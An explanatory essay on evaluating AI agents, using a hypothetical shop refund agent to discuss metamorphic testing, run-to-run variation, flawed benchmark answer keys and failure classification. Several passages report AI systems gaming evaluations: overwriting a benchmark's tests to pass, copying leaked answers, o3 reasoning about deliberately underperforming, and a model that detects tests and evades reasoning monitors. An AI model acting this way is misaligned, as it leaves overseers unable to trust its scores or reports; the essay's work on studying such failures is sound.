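Here ∀x means "for every x", and ≡ means that the two formulas are true in the same circumstances. If B stands for "is a bird" and F stands for "can fly", then "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird." Whatever follows from one sentence also follows from the other, even though both are false.

Swapping words gives no such guarantee. "My car has four wheels" implies that the speaker owns a car. If a tester replaces "car" with "vehicle" only in the first statement, it no longer implies the second, and a model is right to change its answer.

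LGMT has 20 relations of this kind. Some rewrite a premise or the conclusion, some reorder or repeat the premises, and some replace meaningful names with symbols, so that "social media application" becomes "property P". Zhou and colleagues ran 3,091 tests on each of six models:

| Model | Relation violated | Source answer wrong | Share of those wrong answers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | 26.7% | 38% |
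| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% | 26.5% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 24.7% | 30.1% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 22.1% | 30.6% | 29% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 29.4% | 27.6% | 50% |

The last column follows from the paper's figures for cases where both answers were wrong and identical. Such cases are common, so even these tests missed at least half of the wrong source answers.

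In a sample of 360 violations, Zhou and colleagues found five false alarms, or 1.4%, a much lower rate than LLMORPH's. In four of them the translation into English had changed the meaning, and in one the software had misread the model's answer. However, GPT-5.4 screened the sample first, and people checked only the 54 cases it flagged. If GPT-5.4 missed a changed meaning in 5% of the other 306, the true rate would be between 5% and 6%, still far below 40%.

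The method works only where the input has a formal version, and the rewritten sentences can sound strange. One relation adds "or five times five equals one" to the conclusion, which doesn't change the logic but isn't something a customer would write. The shop could still use the method on its return policy, which it may already have written as formulas for its invariants. "Goods that arrived within the last 30 days are returnable" is equivalent to "Goods that are not returnable did not arrive within the last 30 days." The agent should make the same decisions with either sentence in its instructions.

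The LGMT results also suggest some caution in following Terragni's advice to track the violation rate over time. When Zhou and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-5.2's instructions, violations fell from 26.8% to 18.6%, but wrong source answers fell only from 26.7% to 24.8%. The model had mainly become more consistent, and it gave the same wrong answer twice in 18.2% of cases, up from 16.4%.

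### Would the agent have disagreed with itself anyway?

Two runs can also disagree by chance, even when the wording is identical. Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could and concluded that this ruled out random variation, but commercial services can return different answers even at zero. Zheng and colleagues warn that testers who run each input only once may mistake ordinary variation for a defect, and they recommend repeated runs and significance tests.

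The control for this is a group of pairs of identical inputs, which LLMORPH happens to include because one of its 36 relations makes no change. Cho and colleagues found violations in 10% of those tests, compared with 17% for paraphrases. More than half of the disagreements between paraphrases might therefore have occurred without any paraphrasing. The comparison is rough because the paraphrase tests contain a larger proportion of the two tasks with the fewest violations. With the same mix of tasks, the gap would probably be wider.

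For the control to be fair, the two groups must differ only in wording. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measures how much models' analyses of customer feedback vary between runs, keeping the prompt, data, provider settings and surrounding software fixed.

Suppose the shop runs 200 pairs of identical requests and 200 pairs in which one request is reworded. The end states disagree in 20 of the identical pairs (10%) and 36 of the reworded ones (18%). The excess is 8 percentage points. If the two samples are independent, its 95% confidence interval is

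(d_r − d_u) ± 1.96 √( d_r(1 − d_r)/n_r + d_u(1 − d_u)/n_u )

where d_r and d_u are the rates of disagreement for reworded and unchanged pairs, and n_r and n_u are the numbers of pairs. This gives 0.08 ± 0.068, or about 1 to 15 points. The wording probably matters, but the effect could be tiny or larger than the agent's ordinary variation.

About 20 disagreements would have been expected anyway, so the excess doesn't show which of the 36 are due to the wording. To investigate a particular pair, the shop can run each version ten times. If the agent pays the $40 in all ten runs of the original request but in only three runs of the reworded one, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

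The control also does not reveal rewordings that changed the meaning. If 10 of the 200 rewordings turned a return into an exchange, those 10 could account for five of the eight points.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers a simpler rule, which is to disregard any difference smaller than the spread between runs. This is sensible when there are only a few runs, but with enough pairs the shop can establish a difference much smaller than the variation between single runs.

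### Using the same requests in both groups

The interval becomes narrower if the shop uses the same 200 requests for both groups. Some requests, such as vague ones, will produce disagreements whether or not anyone rewords them. Suppose the results for each request are:

| | Reworded pair agrees | Reworded pair disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged pair agrees | 158 | 22 |
| Unchanged pair disagrees | 6 | 14 |

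The totals are the same as before, 20 and 36. But only the 22 requests that disagreed just when reworded and the 6 that disagreed just when unchanged reveal anything about the effect of wording. Calling these numbers b and c, and the number of requests n, the interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The excess is still 8 points, but the interval is now about 3 to 13. How much the interval narrows depends on how many requests disagree in both groups. If the overlap is no larger than expected by chance, the two formulas give the same interval.

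If the shop has to use the paired formula, it can save money by running each request three times, twice with its original wording and once reworded, and using the first run in both pairs. This takes 600 runs instead of 800, but the two groups are no longer independent, so the earlier formula doesn't apply.

If the shop tests several rewordings of each request, the results for those rewordings will also be related. It can then use a bootstrap. The shop draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, keeps all the rewordings of each request drawn, and recalculates the excess. After 1,000 such draws, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval.

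A comparison with unchanged pairs can still miss an effect. Suppose the agent grants a particular refund with probability p when the request is in its original wording and with probability q when it is reworded. Two original runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and an original and a reworded run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The difference is

(p − q)(2p − 1)

If the agent grants the original request half the time, this is zero whatever q is. Even if the agent granted every reworded request, both groups would still disagree 50% of the time.

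A fourth run solves the problem, because the shop can then run each wording twice. It subtracts the average disagreement between runs of the same wording from the disagreement between runs of different wordings. The result is (p − q)², which is zero only if the wording makes no difference.

### Choosing what to compare with

Identical pairs show whether rewording matters. To claim that a particular change matters, such as changing the customer's name or sex, a tester also needs to know how the agent responds to changes that should be irrelevant. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with 919 medical cases. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure alone does not show gender bias.

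For their main baseline, Yang and colleagues matched the amount of text that the two changes affect, since a larger edit is likely to have a larger effect. They used this approach to repeat an earlier analysis that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed a significant effect, and chance would produce about six at the usual 5% threshold. The method can detect real bias, though, as it found a clear effect of gender in a task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies.

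Two studies closer to agents' work show how much the control can matter. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that required calling the right tools with the right arguments. At a temperature of zero, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks did not get the same mark in all ten identical runs. They also made trivial changes to the prompt, such as removing extra spaces or putting labels around the request.

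For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the paper's figures imply that two identical runs received different marks on about 1.3% of tasks, while two of the altered prompts received different marks on 2.7% to 4.4%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were about 1% for identical runs and 0.3% to 1.7% for altered prompts, so there is no clear sign that the wording mattered. The paper describes a much larger effect of wording for all three models, but it compares variation in whole scores with variation on individual tasks.

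In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed the format of files that customers might upload. In one example, GPT-4o had to decide which of two patients needed care more urgently. It correctly gave them equal priority when it received their records as plain text, but favoured one when it received the same records as a CSV table. Across 48,000 runs of four systems, the decision changed with the format in 41% of cases.

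Decisions also changed often when the group repeated runs, with an average violation rate of 45% on its stability test, so some of the 41% is probably chance, but probably not all of it. Subtracting one rate from the other wouldn't show how much is chance, because they measure different things. Voting over several answers helped only a little, but choosing a suitable format for each system reduced violations by up to 44%.

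### The missing figures for agents

None of these studies gives an audited false alarm rate for tests that compare an agent's end states after related requests. LLMORPH and LGMT compare written answers, and Chen and colleagues mark single tool calls against an answer key. VIGIL's 89.6% precision applies to rules checked on one run at a time. Gupta examines end states but does not report checking whether the rewritten requests kept their meaning, so changes in meaning may have caused a few of the extra failures.

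The false-alarm rate for agents could be lower than LLMORPH's 40%, because a program can compare two refunds exactly instead of judging whether two texts are similar. But tests of agents can raise false alarms in other ways, for example when the shop hasn't fully restored the database, or when either a voucher or a refusal would be a correct response to a late return.

The shop could measure its false alarm rate by auditing a random sample of its alarms. For each alarm, the support manager would read the two requests and decide whether they call for the same end state before seeing what the agent did. The manager would then look at the results and record the cause of any false alarm. If 10 out of 100 alarms were false, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 17%, which is precise enough to tell whether the tests save the manager time.

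## How far answer keys and judges can be trusted

An audit of false alarms is valid only if the support manager's verdicts are right, just as an error rate is valid only if the answer key is right. Critics of ground-truth evaluation object that the key is often wrong or incomplete, and that in many tests another language model supplies it. When an agent disagrees with the key, the mistake may therefore be in the key.

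### Wrong answers in τ-bench

The designers of τ-bench tested and revised its tasks before publication, but many errors remained. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues reviewed every airline and shop task by hand in *SABER* (2025). In one shop task, the policy lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of it, but the answer key requires an exchange for an identical one. In one airline task, the policy allows compensation for a delay only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. The customer wants to do neither, but the key requires the agent to issue a $150 certificate. An agent that follows the policy fails both tasks.

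This audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, by Rabanser and colleagues' count. Cuadron and colleagues also judged the customer's instructions too vague in 31 of the airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. For example, some simulated customers ask to pay with "the credit card" when they have two on file, and only one is correct according to the answer key.

The group corrected the keys, clarified the instructions and tested three models on both versions of the airline tasks:

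| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 came last on the original tasks and first on the corrected ones. With only 50 tasks, the small gaps in the first column could be due to chance, but they would have misled anyone who used them to choose a model.

Better answer keys explain only part of the rise, because clearer instructions also make a task easier. Some corrections shouldn't affect the grade. For example, one mainly removes flight searches from the reference solution, and searching doesn't change the database that τ-bench compares.

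### Scores on the clean tasks

The Princeton study used only the 26 tasks that passed this audit by Cuadron's group at Amazon, but its website also gives results for the full set. These are averages over the 13 agents listed on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the original tasks and on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for the clean ones:

| | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
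| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 44% | 62% |
| Predictability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

If the two pages cover the same agents, accuracy on the 24 flawed tasks was about 25%. Some of those passes may have been undeserved, since an agent can match a wrong answer key by breaking the policy in the same way the key does.

Consistency probably stayed level because some of the flaws raise it and others lower it. An agent that always gives the right answer to a task with a wrong key fails every time, which scores as perfect consistency. Vague instructions lower consistency because the simulated customer's choices vary between runs. Robustness is one accuracy divided by another, and a wrong key lowers both, so the ratio may change little.

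Predictability rose because wrong answer keys make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 100 results, and 90 of them are right. If 20 of the keys are wrong, and the agent's mistakes are spread evenly across results with right and wrong keys, 18 of its 90 right results count as failures. Its measured accuracy is then 72%, so it appears overconfident by 18 percentage points.

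More generally, let c be the confidence of a perfectly calibrated agent and w the share of wrong keys. If the agent never matches a wrong key by accident, its measured accuracy is (1 − w)c and its apparent overconfidence is

c − (1 − w)c = wc

The penalty grows with c, so wrong keys do the most damage to the scores of agents that are confident and right.

However, an agent that claims 90% confidence in everything would also look better calibrated on any set of tasks where it succeeds more often. The leaderboard's discrimination score helps check for this by measuring the probability that an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure. The average was 0.55 on all tasks and 0.56 on the clean ones, compared with 0.5 for guessing. On the clean tasks, the agents' overall confidence fitted their results better, but it still barely distinguished successes from failures.

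### Tests that an idle agent can pass

Faulty tests can also raise scores. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. It passes these because the right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. A GPT-4o agent scored 35% on the airline tasks.

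Zhu and colleagues look for two kinds of fault in benchmarks. A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent can succeed without the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, or if a capable agent can't succeed. It lacks outcome validity if the grade doesn't match what the agent achieved. The group developed a checklist from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. They then applied it to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the effect of the faults they found. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, and seven with outcome validity.

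In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, the tests are in a password-protected archive that the agent can overwrite without the password. An agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points.

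The group says τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%. That is true for the idle agent, but an agent that reads the policy and refuses a forbidden request deserves its pass. The grade is the same in both cases, so the size of the error depends on how many of an agent's correct refusals were made for the wrong reasons.

An idle agent, which ends every conversation without calling a tool, is still an easy way for the shop to check its test suite. The shop could also run a scripted agent that carries out the reference solution and should pass every task. Somebody should examine any task that the idle agent passes or the scripted agent fails.

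### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. Three experts checked each task before OpenAI released the collection in 2024, and most leading developers reported their scores on it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports a new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

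- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix didn't need. One test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report never mentions, so a good fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task hadn't asked for. One task describes a single problem with a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

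The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI picked, which were ones a strong model had trouble with. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was evidence that models had memorized some of its tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost unsolvable. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter with that name. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks, so they must have seen those tasks in training. A model could therefore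 score higher because it remembered more of the tasks. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

An audit that starts from failures finds tests that are too strict and overlooks those that are too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigator agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Teams of five engineers judged 249 broken.

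Some of the tasks that the engineers called broken can still be passed. If the engineers are right, 66% of the tasks are sound, but the best model passed 80.3% of all tasks, so it must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little could explain some of these passes, but the engineers gave that as the main fault in only 9.4% of tasks. For the other passes, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or the engineers may have been too strict.

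### Biased judges and ignorant judges

A program can't check a reply to an angry customer against an answer key, so testers often use an LLM judge for such cases. Judges can make mistakes because of bias or lack of knowledge, and these two problems need different remedies.

A judge that compares two replies may favour the one it reads first. If it picks reply A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second, the shop can run every comparison in both orders and average the results, which gives A 60%. This cancels the order effect if it is the same size in both directions. Judges may also favour longer replies. The shop can counter this by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply gives the correct return period, instead of asking which reply is better. A judge may also prefer text from its own model family, so a judge from another company is a sensible choice.

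None of this helps a judge that lacks the correct answer. If the refund agent wrongly says that the shop does not take back sale items, a judge without the policy may rate the reply as clear, polite and plausible, whichever order the replies appear in. A second judge from another company may miss the error too, because it may also have only the common rule that sale items can't be returned. The shop has to give the judge the policy or a correct reference answer, so that the judge only has to compare the reply with that text. The judgment then depends on the text being correct and up to date.

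An LLM judge can make mistakes even when it has the right answer. In WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, some questions have no answer, and the key for these is "N/A". Zhu and colleagues found that the LLM judge marked empty replies to these questions as correct. They recommend measuring how accurate a judge is and how consistent its verdicts are before relying on it.

For some questions, nobody can supply a reference answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and had them choose one from each pair. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In Sarah Wang's rerun, published in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

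With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result in the original study is weak evidence of skill. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree about which proposal is better. Judging research takes more expertise than judging refunds, but the results suggest that a model that is better at solving problems won't necessarily be a better judge.

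### Judges that read traces

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a task closer to the shop's. They gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the traces of failed runs from τ-bench's airline tasks, with the policy and the answer key. They asked the judges to decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault by checking, step by step, whether the agent broke the policy, whether it did what the customer asked, and whether the key contradicted the policy or the database.

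The researchers then checked all 50 tasks themselves and considered 25 flawed. Measured against their verdicts, the judges missed little but raised many false alarms:

| Judge | Tasks flagged | Flawed tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks flagged (of 25) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

Keeping just the tasks that both judges flagged would remove only some of the false alarms, because at least six of those tasks were sound. A person who read only the tasks that GPT-5 flagged would read 35 tasks instead of 50 and miss two flawed ones.

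The judges may be better than the table suggests, because their scores depend on whose verdicts are used as the answer key. Claude flagged all 24 tasks that the Amazon group's audit had flagged, and four of Claude's nine supposed false alarms were among them. If a task counts as flawed when either group of people flagged it, 85% of Claude's alarms were correct instead of 73%.

Judges can also catch failures that an answer key leaves out. Kirgis and colleagues used a judge to look for runs in which a simulated customer talked the agent into breaking the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The comparison covers only 13 tasks and relies on the judge's labels. Rabanser and colleagues list the same dependence on an LLM judge as a limitation of their own safety scores.

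### Agents that recognise a test

Even if the answer key is correct and the judge is perfect, an agent that detects a test may behave differently in it than in use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), which Mowshowitz quotes, reports that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

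Earlier models also showed signs in their reasoning that they recognized a test, and such recognition can raise or lower scores. While working on the task with the "edit_only" parameter, GPT-5.2 wrote that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Kirgis and colleagues describe web agents that found a benchmark's dataset online, recognized it and copied the answers. They also quote a safety test in which o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would lead to a penalty.

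Every method has this problem when the shop tests in a simulated copy. If the refund agent is more careful there than with real customers, repeated runs will give the same result, reworded requests will get the same refund, no invariant will fail, and the end states will match the key. Invariants and expert review can still catch the difference if the shop applies them to live runs.

Signs of recognition don't prove that behaviour changes. The shop could check by replaying a random sample of live requests in the simulated copy and comparing the refunds. It would need a control, because two runs can differ by chance. It could also write a metamorphic test in which only one version of the simulated shop has obvious signs of being a test, such as a customer called "Test User 3". The refunds should be the same in both versions. A difference would show that the signs matter, but equal refunds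 could also mean that the agent had recognised both versions as tests.

### Repairing the keys

Defenders of ground truth can answer that people found all these errors by checking and can correct them. *τ-bench* has since adopted many fixes to its airline, shop and telecoms tasks, including some from Amazon's audit and some from Anthropic. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, published corrections to 28 of its 89 tasks. Claude Code's score with Opus 4.6 then rose by 12.1%. Old and new scores are not comparable after such a correction, so a tester has to run the older agents again.

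Correcting a benchmark can leave many of its errors in place. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random sample of 200 of the 1,534 development tasks in BIRD, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries, and found errors in 68. BIRD's maintainers had published an update in November 2025 after their own manual review, but it left 47 of those 68 tasks unchanged.

Having several people label each task helps, but they can all miss the same problem. Three experts had reviewed and passed each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes such errors in the labels of similar benchmarks. Some task descriptions put essential information behind a link that a model without web access can't open, so those tasks should have been labeled "underspecified". Other tasks had tests that were labeled adequate although they required an exact error message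 that the description never gave.

Even careful reviewers sometimes disagree about which step in a trace caused a failure, and a single reviewer's label hides this. For *CUADebug* (2026), two people separately read 204 failed runs by agents that operate computers. They named the same step as the root cause in 85.8% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

Running queries against the database can expose mistakes in an answer key that a reader would overlook. For example, a query that returns no rows can reveal a misspelled name in the key. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) presents an agent that audits answer keys by running such queries step by step, then writes a report for an expert. But running a query can't determine what an ambiguous question meant.

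### How much error remains

Wrong answer keys also cause false alarms. As with metamorphic tests, the better the agent, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose the refund agent is wrong in 3% of cases and 2% of the shop's answer keys are wrong. If every wrong key produces a failure, the measured failure rate is about 4.9%, and about two in five reported failures are correct results checked against a wrong key.

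To estimate how many answer keys are wrong, a tester needs a random sample that includes tasks the agents pass. BIRD is the only benchmark discussed here with such a sample. The 68 errors in 200 tasks give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 41% for the error rate in the whole development set. The 47 errors that remained after the update give a rate of 18% to 30%, or higher if any of the maintainers' changes were wrong.

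Audits that begin with suspicious tasks don't give such an estimate. Kirgis and colleagues treated a very low success rate as one sign of a flawed task. When they removed the 25 tasks they considered flawed, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that it was only 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing 25 equally hard tasks with correct keys would have raised the average just as much, so the rise doesn't show that the keys were wrong. The evidence for that has to come from the reviewers' reasons for rejecting each task.

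Two independent audits can give a rough idea of what both missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ flawed tasks, with m in common, and each has the same chance of finding any flaw, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

Biologists use this formula to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping. For τ-bench's airline tasks, Kirgis and colleagues found 25 flawed tasks and the Amazon group found 24, with 20 in common, so N is 30. Together they found 29, which would leave one undiscovered. The true total may be higher, because both audits will tend to find the flaws that are easiest to spot. Any sound tasks that the auditors wrongly rejected would make the estimate too high.

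The two audits also differ on which tasks are clean. Five of the 26 tasks that the Princeton study treated as clean are among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues rejected. In one case, the Amazon group had flagged only one of two tasks with the same fault.

The shop could measure how thorough its reviewers are by planting errors. It would secretly change 20 correct answers in its test suite and ask the support manager to check the whole suite. If the manager finds 16 of the planted errors and 12 real ones, the manager's detection rate is about 80%, and the suite probably contained about 15 real errors, three of them still undiscovered. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. A $400 refund for a $40 kettle would be too easy to spot. If the manager has misunderstood a policy for years, the manager would miss the real errors that result, and the estimate would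 not account for them.

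## How failures are classified, and which method finds each class

Even with a sound answer key, the shop has to classify the agent's failures before it can decide which tests to rely on, what to repair and whether to let the agent serve customers. Each of these decisions needs a different classification.

### Two questions and four classes

Inconsistencies and rule violations can overlap, because an agent may break a rule in every run or only in some. Each case is therefore classified by whether the result varies between runs and whether any run breaks a written rule. Both, either or neither may be true, which gives four combinations.

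| Class | Method that finds it | What the tester must know | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result varies, no rule broken | Repeated or reworded runs | When two results ought to agree | The agent tells one customer 30 days and another 60 |
| Result varies, rule broken | Repeated or reworded runs, or invariant checks | When results ought to agree, or the rule | Faced with the same impostor, the agent sometimes pays without an identity check and sometimes checks and refuses |
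| Result stable, rule broken | Invariant checks | The rule | The agent pays every customer before verifying who they are |
| Result stable, no rule broken, but wrong | Ground truth | The correct result | The agent tells everyone that sale items can't be returned |

The description of the last class includes the words "but wrong" because a good run is also stable and breaks no rule. Telling the two apart requires knowing the right result. Mehta's division of questions by consistency and correctness has no place for a run that reaches the right result by breaking a rule.

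A failure's class depends on the shop's rules as well as on the agent. If the shop writes a rule about sale items, that error moves from the fourth class to the third.

### Labelling a task

The shop can classify a task in five steps:

1. **Repeat it.** Restore the simulated shop before each run and run the task ten times with the same wording. Compare the refunds and the facts in the replies, ignoring differences in phrasing.
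2. **Reword it.** Write a few other versions of the request, have someone confirm that they ask for the same thing, and run each several times. If any results from these two steps differ, mark the task as unstable.
3. **Check the rules.** Apply the invariants to every trace and end state so far. Note which rules the agent broke and in how many runs.
4. **Compare with the truth.** The support manager works out the correct result before seeing what the agent did, then compares every distinct result with it.
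5. **Record the class.** If every result was acceptable and the agent broke no rule, the task is a success. Otherwise, the marks from steps 2 and 3 determine the class.

Step 4 also clears some false alarms. For example, if the agent refuses a late return in some runs and offers a voucher in others, the manager may accept both. The shop must also decide how to treat runs in which the agent hands the case over to staff. Pan and colleagues would count handing over as reliable behaviour when the agent lacks enough support for a conclusion.

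Ten runs can still miss a rare mistake, so the shop will record some unstable tasks as successes.

A single label can also hide a second fault. For example, an agent that wrongly refuses all sale items may also skip the identity check in a few runs. The task then counts as stable and rule-breaking, but fixing the identity check would not fix the refusals.

### A batch of 100 tasks

Suppose the shop labels 100 tasks and finds that 20 go wrong at least once:

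| | No rule broken | Rule broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Result varies | 7 | 2 |
| Result stable | 7 | 4 |

Repeated and reworded runs flag the 9 tasks with varying results, and invariants flag the 6 with broken rules. Both methods flag 2 of these tasks, so together they flag 9 + 6 − 2 = 13. The other 7 failing tasks are stable errors, which are among the 87 tasks that neither method flags.

The manager would have to check all 87 to be sure of finding all 7. But a random sample of 30 would contain two or three on average, and the chance that it contained none is under 5%. A sample of that size is enough to learn that such errors exist and roughly how common they are.

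Ground truth alone could also miss some of the 20. If the agent paid the right person the right amount but checked their identity too late in three of the four stable, rule-breaking tasks, a comparison of end states would pass all three. A tester who runs each task only once will also miss some of the unstable failures.

### Sorting failures by cause

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used classification of failures by cause, which detection alone doesn't reveal. MAST covers systems in which several agents divide up a task. For example, one agent might write code and another review it.

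The group used grounded theory, a method from the social sciences in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. Expert annotators studied 150 traces, described what had gone wrong and grouped the descriptions. They arrived at 14 failure modes in three categories:

| Category | Failure modes |
| --- | --- |
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
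| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking the result incompletely or not at all; checking it incorrectly |

To test whether different people would apply these definitions in the same way, the group measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa:

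κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of labels that match and p_e is the share that would match by chance. A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88, which is high, although people who work out definitions together may share a misreading.

Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues used an LLM judge to extend the labels to more than 1,600 traces from seven systems. Measured against human labels, the judge had an accuracy of 94% and a κ of 0.77. These figures imply a chance agreement (p_e) of about 0.74, which is what one would expect if a typical failure mode were absent from about 85% of traces. A judge that always answered "absent" would then be right about 85% of the time, so the 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds.

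A run can succeed even when its trace contains a failure mode. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that incorrect verification was the failure mode that best distinguished failed runs from successful ones. It occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed traces and 14% of its successful ones, but for GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 94% and 50%. Part of the difference between failed and successful runs follows from the definition of incorrect verification, since an agent can approve a faulty output only if there is one.

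MAST also reflects the systems it was derived from, whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that each keep private records. Three of MAST's modes, such as losing the shared conversation history, don't arise among these agents, but other failures do, such as never discovering that another agent has a capability the task needs.

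For single agents as well as groups, Pan and colleagues sort failures by the level at which they arise, and each level suggests a different repair:

| Level | Example for the refund agent | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical component | The policy search returns last year's policy | Check the source and date of documents |
| Operational loop | The agent keeps retrying a failed payment | Limit retries and pass the case to staff |
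| Conduct | The agent issues a refund it has no authority to issue | Enforce permissions outside the agent |
| Network and governance | A second agent approves the refund without checking it | Require independent verification |

One incident can involve failures at several levels. If the agent finds the old policy, skips the check that would have shown that the policy was out of date, and then exceeds its authority, the shop has three failures to fix.

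The same cause can produce failures in more than one of the four classes. For example, an agent may ignore an instruction every time or only occasionally. Some causes can still be checked with invariants. *Maat* (2026) maps several MAST modes to fixed checks, such as whether one agent's message to the next contains every required field. The paper presents this mapping as conceptual coverage, not as proof that the checks catch every case.

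Elkoussy and Perez sort violations by the type of rule broken, so they don't need a judge. Their six layers distinguish violations such as taking a forbidden branch, calling tools in the wrong order, making too many or too few calls, and passing the wrong arguments. All seven models were weakest on the overall order of calls. This sorting is exact, but it covers only failures that break a rule.

### Why the first wrong step is hard to find

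To repair an agent, a developer usually has to know where in the trace it went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, look for the decisive error, which is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed. If Y(t) is 1 when the run succeeds after someone corrects step t, and 0 otherwise, the decisive error is

t* = min { t : step t is wrong and Y(t) = 1 }

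In one example, a system has to count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieves a table that includes the film *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent leaves the film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answers five instead of six. The decisive error is at step 16, although it only becomes visible at step 19. Someone who looked only at the end of the trace might blame the final count or suspect that the table was incomplete.

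The definition also depends on a run that never took place. A developer can correct step 16 and let the agent continue, but the agent may behave differently each time. If it succeeds in seven of ten continuations, Y(16) isn't clearly 1 or 0.

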